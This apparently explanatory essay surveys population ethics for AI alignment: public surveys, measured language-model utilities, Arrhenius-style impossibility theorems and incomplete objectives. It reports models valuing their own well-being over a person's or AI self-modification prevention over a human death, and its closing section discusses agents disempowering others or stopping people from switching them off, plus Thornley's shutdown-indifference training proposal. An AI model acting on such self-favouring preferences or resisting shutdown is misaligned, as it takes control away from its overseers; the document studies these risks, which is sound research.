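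Surveys suggest that people care about humanity's survival. In a US study reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 143 of 183 participants said human extinction would be bad. Participants also tended to think people have a moral obligation to prevent it, with an average answer of 5.69 on a scale from 1 to 7. But extinction would normally kill everyone alive, so these answers don't show how much weight participants gave to people who would never be born.

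### What people think about adding lives

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports surveys of members of the public. In two of its studies, participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, rather than morally neutral. If raters generally share this view, pooling their preferences would not produce a strictly person-affecting objective.

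In four other studies, Caviola and colleagues found that participants preferred populations with higher total welfare and also those with higher average welfare. Their concern for averages led participants to judge it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised the average, a conclusion few philosophers would accept. For example, adding ten people at −5 to a population of ten people at −10 raises the average from −10 to −7.5 but lowers the total from −100 to −150.

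Participants preferred the better total more strongly when the researchers prompted them to reflect. A reward model trained on quick answers could therefore learn a different population ethics from one trained on considered answers, even if the same raters gave both.

Participants also seemed to give suffering extra weight. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that the researchers asked what ratio of happy to unhappy people would justify pushing a button to create a new world. The average answer was roughly 100 to 1. If each unhappy life is as bad as each happy life is good, this amounts to giving suffering about 100 times the weight of happiness. A few very high answers can pull up an average, so the typical participant may have wanted a much lower ratio.

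Reinstein summarised two expert evaluations of the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, and called the paper a strong start that needs further work. Most people have never thought about these questions, and their answers may depend on which populations a survey offers as alternatives. That is a reason for caution before training a system on those answers.

### How language models trade off lives

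Developers also use language models to rate answers, so the models' own preferences can enter the training data. Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure these preferences by asking 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They found the utilities that best explained each model's choices. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1% of the time.

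To compare lives, the researchers varied the number N of lives or other goods at stake and fitted the curve

utility = a × ln(N) + b

with separate values of a and b for each group. Two quantities count as equal if they have the same utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may give different answers.

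The curve builds in an assumption about how to add up lives. Going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000, whereas simply counting lives would make the second step 1,000 times as large. The curve can also turn a mild preference into a large exchange rate. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((difference in b) / a). A difference of 0.69 implies a rate of about ten to one when a is 0.3 but about three to one when a is 0.6, so the same difference in b produces a more extreme rate when the model responds less to numbers.

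Mazeika and colleagues also studied how GPT-4o discounts money over one to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted its choices better than a constant discount factor. On a hyperbolic curve, the weight on later money falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If the weight drops to one half after ten months, it is 14% after 60 months on a hyperbolic curve, compared with 1.6% with a constant factor. These choices concern money, so they don't show how the model would weigh later people's welfare.

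The measured utilities barely changed when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or put them after unrelated software logs. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested a more demanding change, varying the task itself. Five models chose between 50 outcomes, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order of outcomes stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

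Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most troubling example. For six of seven world regions, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other tasks.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shift by a factor of 2.47 for the typical pair of outcomes. This figure needs more caution because they calculate an exchange rate by dividing one utility by another, so the result depends on the zero point. The choices fix utilities only up to a constant, and the researchers set "no change" at zero. If two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, the ratio is 2. If "no change" had come out 0.5 higher, the utilities would be 1.5 and 0.5, and the ratio would be 3. Some of the shift between tasks may therefore come from how models judge "no change". Mazeika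 and colleagues' exchange rates avoid this problem because they match quantities with equal utility.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) questions whether models' preferences are coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, models met this standard in only 59.5% of cases, although they ranked the versions correctly 97% of the time when comparing them directly.

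The test is strict in that one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure, but too easy in that a model passes if it ignores the differences and always picks the same side. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80%, but its choices changed little between versions. Scores were highest for outcomes about life and species, where models that reasoned before answering scored 89%. Ajayi and colleagues appear to have left out outcomes that could vary only in quantity, so their criticism is not based on a direct test of the exchange rates between numbers of lives.

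Stated preferences may also be a poor guide to what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose the option with the highest measured utility in just over 60% of open-ended questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats their method for lives saved in different countries, religions and species, and reports a gap between measured utilities and behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares how models rank 16 values in the abstract with the values their choices favour in 3,000 dilemmas.

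*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* sets the average utility of its outcomes at zero, while Trhlik and colleagues set zero at "no change". Neither point is the zero level for a life. The exchange rates concern saving or improving existing lives, so they cannot show what critical level, if any, a model applies to new ones. To find out, researchers would have to ask models to choose between creating people at different welfare levels and creating nobody.

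## Impossibility theorems and objectives that leave comparisons open

Several judgements that most people find obvious about which populations are better contradict one another, so better surveys would not settle which populations an AI system should prefer. Philosophers have proved this in a series of impossibility theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations can meet all of a few plausible conditions. One response is to let an objective leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

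### A contradiction in four steps

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* takes one of the simplest theorems from an unpublished book by Arrhenius. It uses four conditions:

- Quality: some population in which everyone has very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, of lives barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: raising everyone's welfare and also adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse.
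- Inequality aversion: take a few well-off people and any level between theirs and a lower one. If enough other people are at the lower level, putting everyone at the level in between is at least as good.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with higher welfare is better.

Suppose ten people at welfare level 10 are the kind of population the quality condition requires, and lives at level 1 or below are at best barely worth living.

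| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten people at 10 | 100 | 10 |
| B | Ten people at 11 and 290 at 0.5 | 255 | 0.85 |
| C | 300 people at 0.9 | 270 | 0.9 |
| D | 300 people at 1 | 300 | 1 |

1. B is at least as good as A, by dominance addition. The original ten gain a unit each, and the 290 newcomers have lives worth living.
2. C is at least as good as B, by inequality aversion. The ten lose 101 units between them, and the 290 gain 116.
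3. D is better than C, by egalitarian dominance.
4. D is therefore better than A. But A is at least as good as D, by quality.

The numbers are only an example. Someone who cares less about equality might want more than 290 newcomers before accepting step 2, but inequality aversion guarantees that some number is enough. The same steps work from any starting population.

Arrhenius usually states dominance addition more cautiously, as the claim that A is not better than B. Thomas shows in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* that this hardly changes the proof. If A were at least as good as D, it would be better than C, and so better than B, which the cautious version rules out.

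Every consistent theory avoids the cycle by violating at least one of the conditions that produce it. The total view violates quality. The average view violates dominance addition, since B's average is far below A's. Critical-level utilitarianism with a level of 2 also violates dominance addition, since it scores A at 80 and B at −345.

### Arrhenius's six conditions

Somebody who already thinks that adding lives worth living can make things worse may not mind giving up dominance addition. The theorem that Arrhenius published in 2000 does without it. It shows that any ranking based on welfare alone must violate one of three principles or imply one of three unwelcome conclusions. The principles are:

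- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing ones, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
- Minimal non-extreme priority: for some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.

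The conclusions are the repugnant, the sadistic and the anti-egalitarian. The last is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size and lower average welfare.

The total view implies the repugnant conclusion, while the average view and positive critical levels imply the sadistic conclusion. Geometrism, which gives the best-off people the most weight, implies the anti-egalitarian conclusion. A worst-off rule avoids all three but violates minimal non-extreme priority, because under it no gains to other people can make up for one slightly negative life.

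Eckersley paraphrases the sadistic conclusion as a preference for adding a few horribly tortured people over any large enough group with positive welfare. Arrhenius's own definition uses the word "can", so a single case of preferring to add one person at welfare −1 rather than two people at welfare 1 is enough to meet it. An objective could therefore pass a test based on the paraphrase and still imply the sadistic conclusion as Arrhenius defines it.

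This proof also assumes that the ranking compares every pair of populations. Arrhenius conceded that the proof fails without this assumption, but doubted that anyone who cares only about welfare has a good reason to leave populations unranked. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) gives a theorem with five conditions that also applies to incomplete rankings. Thomas found a mistake in an earlier step of Arrhenius's argument, but a slightly stronger condition fixes it.

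An incomplete ranking therefore still breaks at least one condition on the list. The conditions require certain outcomes to be at least as good as others, and a ranking breaks a condition whenever it leaves one of those comparisons open. But leaving a comparison open may be easier to accept than ranking the two outcomes the wrong way round.

### A ranking that avoids both conclusions

Sakamoto shows that a complete ranking can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions while meeting four standard requirements. It ignores who has which welfare level, never counts a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person as a loss, and counts any gain that costs nobody anything as an improvement. It also doesn't jump when welfare changes slightly in a population of fixed size. The ranking uses the formula

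value = f(sum of g(welfare)) + geometric mean of welfare

The function f is always increasing but has an upper bound. The geometric mean of n welfare levels is the nth root of their product, and here it is set to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below. In a simple version, g leaves welfare unchanged and f(S) = S / (|S| + 100), which never reaches 1.

| Population | f | Geometric mean | Value |
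|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 10 | 0.50 | 10 | 10.50 |
| A million people at 1 | just under 1 | 1 | just under 2 |
| Ten people at 10, plus 100 at 1 | 0.67 | 1.23 | 1.90 |
| Ten people at 10, plus one at −1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One person at 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| A trillion people at 10, plus one at 0 | just under 1 | 0 | just under 1 |

No number of people at 1 can outrank the ten at 10, and adding 100 people at 1 is better than adding one at −1. But in the last two rows, a trillion people living decently, plus one person whose life is neutral, rank below a single person barely surviving in poverty. Sakamoto gives a similar example, in which one life at zero ruins a "galactic utopia", and calls such results unacceptable.

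Sakamoto proves that the impossibility returns under the obvious repair, which is to require that a large enough gain for everyone else can make up for adding one person at zero. In a ranking without jumps, avoiding the sadistic conclusion means that adding one person at zero must be exactly as good as adding any number of people at zero. So if raising the ten people from 10 to 20 makes up for one newcomer at zero, it also makes up for 9,990 of them. Sharing the 200 units equally gives 10,000 people 0.02 each, which is at least as good if equality counts in favour of an outcome. Then 10,000 people at just over 0.02 are better than ten people at 10. The proof does not assume that every pair of populations is comparable.

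Another theorem shows that any ranking that meets the standard requirements must imply one of two conclusions, as long as there is at least one case in which adding a person does not change the outcome's value. One is the Weak Repugnant Conclusion, in which the winning population has welfare just above the critical level. The other is a milder sadistic conclusion, in which adding a worse group is better than adding a better one. Critical-level theories accept the Weak Repugnant Conclusion. The alternative is to let the welfare of unaffected people influence which group it is better to add.

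### Giving up a condition

Arrhenius worried that if our most carefully considered moral beliefs are inconsistent, we may not be able to trust any of them. Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, compares the problem to a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner. It is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. These beliefs can't all be true, but each is almost certainly true. An impossibility theorem likewise proves that at least one of its conditions is false without making the others unreliable.

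Some philosophers give up the quality condition and accept the repugnant conclusion, which the 2021 joint statement allows an adequate theory to imply. Arrhenius replies with the harsher "very repugnant conclusion", that for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible ones, the terrible lives plus enough lives barely worth living would be better than the excellent lives. On the total view, ten people at −10 plus 201 people at 1 rank above ten people at 10, because their total welfare is 101 rather than 100. Someone could accept the original conclusion and reject this one by giving suffering extra weight, but Arrhenius's five conditions still can't all hold.

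Knutsson rejects conditions that many others take for granted. Four of Arrhenius's six theorems assume that gains in some people's positive welfare can make up for somebody else's negative welfare. Knutsson thinks such a trade would be immoral, so he doesn't regard these theorems as a problem. The other two compare high and low positive welfare, and Knutsson denies that positive welfare exists.

This position is consistent, and it shows that a theorem's force depends on whether its conditions are accepted. It also implies that the best population is an empty one. Knutsson welcomes that implication, but most people who think their own lives are good would not want a powerful system to act on it.

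### Welfare without small steps

The theorems also depend on an assumption called finite fine-grainedness, which says that a finite number of slight reductions in welfare can turn an excellent life into a terrible one. Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* illustrates the case against this assumption with an example from Roger Crisp. You can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster, which feels only mild pleasure but lives as long as you like. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, yet many people would choose Haydn's life however many days the oyster got.

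One way to model this is to give each life two numbers, the first for higher goods such as autonomy and love, and the second for lower goods such as mild pleasure. Haydn's life might be (1, 0) and a hundred-year oyster life (0, 100). Lexical totalism compares populations by their total higher goods and uses total lower goods only to break ties. This is a lexical priority like those for extreme suffering, but it applies to good things as well as bad ones.

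Lexical totalism avoids the cycle by rejecting inequality aversion. It ranks ten lives like Haydn's plus any number of 99-year oyster lives above a population of only 100-year oyster lives. Thornley agrees that inequality aversion is not very compelling in such a case. The theory also meets all five conditions of Arrhenius's 2011 theorem if "slightly" better or worse means a difference only in lower goods.

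It is harder to explain why welfare should have such gaps. Autonomy and love seem to come in degrees, so a slight loss of either should make a life only slightly worse. Defenders reply that whether a life is meaningful at all, or whether it combines several important goods, may matter most. *Theravāda Buddhism, Finite Fine-grainedness, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2025) argues that Theravāda Buddhists will also deny finite fine-grainedness, but that this allows only some of the possible escapes.

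Thornley answers lexical theories without settling what welfare is. Even if there is a gap between two kinds of life, the probability of having the worse kind can change by tiny amounts. Thornley therefore replaces conditions about losses that are sure to happen with conditions about small increases in risk.

Suppose that improving the lives of 1,000 other people can make up for a one-in-a-million increase in the risk that one person loses their autonomy. Repeating the trade a million times makes the loss certain and improves a billion lives. If no step makes things worse, the whole series doesn't either. This condition about risk therefore implies the original condition about certain losses, which leads to the same contradiction.

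To escape, a lexical theory must say that no number of improvements to lower goods could make up for an increase in such a risk, however small. The increase could be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A coin with that chance of landing heads, flipped a million times a millisecond since the Big Bang, would have less than a 10⁻⁷³ chance of having landed heads even once. Some defenders of lexical priority may accept this result, but lexical rules about extreme suffering have the same problem with small risks.

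### Why learned objectives face the same problem

Eckersley argues that training a system on people's judgements, instead of writing down an objective, does not avoid the problem if the trained network still gives every outcome a single score. Scores always form a complete ranking, and no complete ranking can meet all the conditions. The people who supervise the training also find each condition plausible, so their choices can contain the same cycle.

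Suppose a developer asks people to compare populations A, B, C and D. They pick B over A, C over B, D over C and A over D, each 90% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce these choices, because B's reward would have to be higher than A's, C's higher than B's, D's higher than C's, and A's higher than D's. If all four comparisons appear equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula fits them best when the four rewards are equal. The reward model would then treat firm but conflicting judgements as indifference, and a slight imbalance in the data could decide which population ranks first.

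Some existing methods let people say that they don't know which option is better or that they don't mind. Eckersley suggests a third possibility, that they are torn between aims they can't trade off.

Aliman and Kester (2019) argue in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* that the impossibility theorems don't apply if the value of an outcome depends on the mental states of the people judging it. People in a small, happy population may be appalled by the idea of becoming a vast, poor one, while people in the vast population may be appalled by the idea of shrinking, which might involve mass death.

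This is a good reason to consider how a change would come about. But Arrhenius's conditions compare populations with everything else equal, so they already exclude any killing involved in the change. Letting rankings vary between groups of judges doesn't remove the conflict either, because a single group that ranks A, B, C and D at one time still has to break one of the four conditions.

A more practical objection is that current AI systems never choose between populations like these. Eckersley accepts that the stakes are lower for now, but replies that the same tensions already affect decisions by bureaucracies and the software that advises them. For example, a system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests trades off some people's length of life against other people's quality of life or fertility. People may also trust its recommendations too readily, and a series of small decisions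 can produce an outcome nobody would have approved.

The reply works better for some systems than for others. A hospital that ranks existing patients for a liver transplant doesn't choose how many people will ever live, so these theorems have little to do with its main problems. They matter more for a system that advises on fertility treatment or population policy. Even that system might never face all the options in the cycle in one decision, and its designers could miss the conflict because they see only two options at a time.

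### Leaving two comparisons open

Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the objective. One version uses a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* proves that leaving only one comparison open is never enough to avoid a cycle.

Suppose a designer leaves open only the comparison between A and D. The other three conditions still require B to be at least as good as A, C to be at least as good as B, and D to be better than C. Together they imply that D is better than A, so the comparison isn't open. The same is true of any other single comparison, because the rest of the cycle always implies a ranking of the two options. The designer must therefore leave at least two comparisons open, and two can be enough.

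The other version gives each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that A is better than D. The paper proves that for a cycle of n conditions, the probabilities of violating them can't all be below 1/n. Any complete ranking violates at least one condition, so these probabilities must add up to at least 1. With four conditions, at least one has a 25% or greater chance of being false. In a lottery with a trillion tickets, the chance that any given ticket wins is small enough to ignore, but a short list of moral conditions must include at least one that is open to serious doubt.

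### A range of critical levels

Critical ranges show how a partial order might work. The designer chooses a range of critical levels, such as 0 to 5, instead of a single level. One outcome is better than another only if it scores higher at every level in the range. Each score changes at a constant rate as the critical level rises, so the designer only needs to check the two ends of the range.

If the critical level ranges from 0 to 5, adding a life with welfare 3 raises the score by 3 at the bottom of the range and lowers it by 2 at the top, so the addition makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Adding a life at 6 improves the outcome at both ends of the range, and adding a life at −1 worsens it at both.

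"Neither better nor worse" doesn't mean equally good here. If adding a life at 3 were exactly as good as adding nobody, adding a life at 4 would be better than adding nobody, because 4 is better than 3. But adding a life at 4 is also neither better nor worse than adding nobody.

| Population | Score with a critical level of 0 | Score with a critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 |
| B | 255 | −1,245 |
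| C | 270 | −1,230 |
| D | 300 | −1,200 |

At both ends, C scores higher than B and D scores higher than C, as inequality aversion and egalitarian dominance require. A scores lowest at one end and highest at the other, so its comparisons with B and D are open, which breaks the cycle.

John Broome's theory gives a similar ranking. It has a single neutral level for adding a life, but it is vague where that level lies, just as it is vague how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. It is therefore indeterminate whether adding a life at 3 makes things better, whereas with a critical range it is false that it does. Both approaches give a designer the same list of settled comparisons. Eckersley cites Broome's theory as a plausible example of an uncertain objective, and Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, describes vagueness about value as a promising way to escape or at least soften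 the impossibility theorems.

A critical range weakens the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions but does not remove them. With a range of 0 to 5, no number of people at 1 is better than ten people at 10, but a large enough number is not worse. Adding one person at −10 is neither better nor worse than adding 100 people at 1. The Weak Repugnant Conclusion still applies to lives just above the range, as it does with a fixed critical level of 5.

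### How open comparisons can swallow harm

A critical range is meant to make adding people with middling lives neutral. But on this theory, a harm combined with such an addition may not be a harm overall, though one would expect it to be. Broome called this kind of neutrality "greedy" because a neutral change can make a combination of changes neutral even when the others are good or bad.

Suppose a policy ruins the lives of ten people, lowering each from 10 to −10, and also leads to the birth of 67 people at 3. The ten lose 200 units. The 67 new people add 201 units if the critical level is 0 and subtract 134 if it is 5. The net effect is therefore +1 or −334, so the comparison is open if the critical level can be anywhere from 0 to 5. Without the extra births, the policy would clearly be worse than doing nothing.

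Benefits can disappear in the same way. A treatment that raises ten people from 10 to 12 is clearly good. If it also leads to 11 more births at level 3, the overall effect is +53 at one end of the range of critical levels and −2 at the other. Many large policies affect how many people are born, so a system with a wide range could leave most of its important comparisons open.

The total view does even worse with the harmful policy, since it ranks ruining the ten lives as a slight improvement. An open comparison at least gives the system no reason to prefer the policy, but it also gives no reason to reject it. A single critical level of 5 would have ruled the policy out. A designer could add a separate rule against harming existing people, but then that rule, rather than the range, would protect the ten people.

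### Acting on an incomplete ranking

A system still has to respond somehow when its best options are incomparable. Eckersley lists several possible responses, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, and concedes that none is ideal.

Doing nothing is one of the options, and in medical decisions it can lead to deaths. Asking people is safer when they have time to think and the authority to decide. They may be no more able than the system to rank the options, but they can consider matters the objective leaves out, such as promises and rights. Asking people becomes impractical if the objective leaves too many comparisons open, because they will start approving whatever the system proposes.

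Choosing at random when a comparison is open can lead to a worse result than the system started with. Suppose a planning system begins with a plan that adds a person at 4. It then considers adding nobody, the comparison is open, and the random choice is to switch. Next it considers adding a person at 3, that comparison is open too, and it switches again. It has moved from 4 to 3, which is clearly worse, although neither switch made the plan clearly worse. A rule against choosing anything worse than an option already turned down would prevent this, but the system would need a reliable record of its earlier choices.

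A system can act more easily if it has probabilities for which outcome is better. Eckersley suggests taking the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next action's by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. This rule ignores how much better or worse the outcomes could be. Suppose a system assigns a 60% probability to a critical level of 0 and 40% to a level of 5. It then assigns a 60% probability to a population of 101 people at welfare 1 being better than one of ten people at welfare 10. If the critical level is 0, the larger population is better by only 1 unit, but if the level is 5, it is worse by 454 units.

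The system could instead multiply each score by its probability and add up the results. The expected critical level is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the system ranks every population as critical-level utilitarianism with a level of 2 would. It again settles every comparison, and it again implies the sadistic conclusion. Uncertainty about the right objective therefore makes a system cautious only if its decision rule preserves that uncertainty.

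Eckersley also hopes that uncertain objectives would make powerful systems less dangerous. He conjectures that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others. He also conjectures that an agent with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The paper proves neither conjecture, and the exception in the second could be large. People who can switch an agent off threaten nearly every objective it might have, so an agent unsure what to value could still have a reason to stop them.

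Thornley has also proposed using incomplete preferences more directly, by training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to avoid shutdown. It would still need preferences between runs of the same length, or it would have no reason to do its work well.
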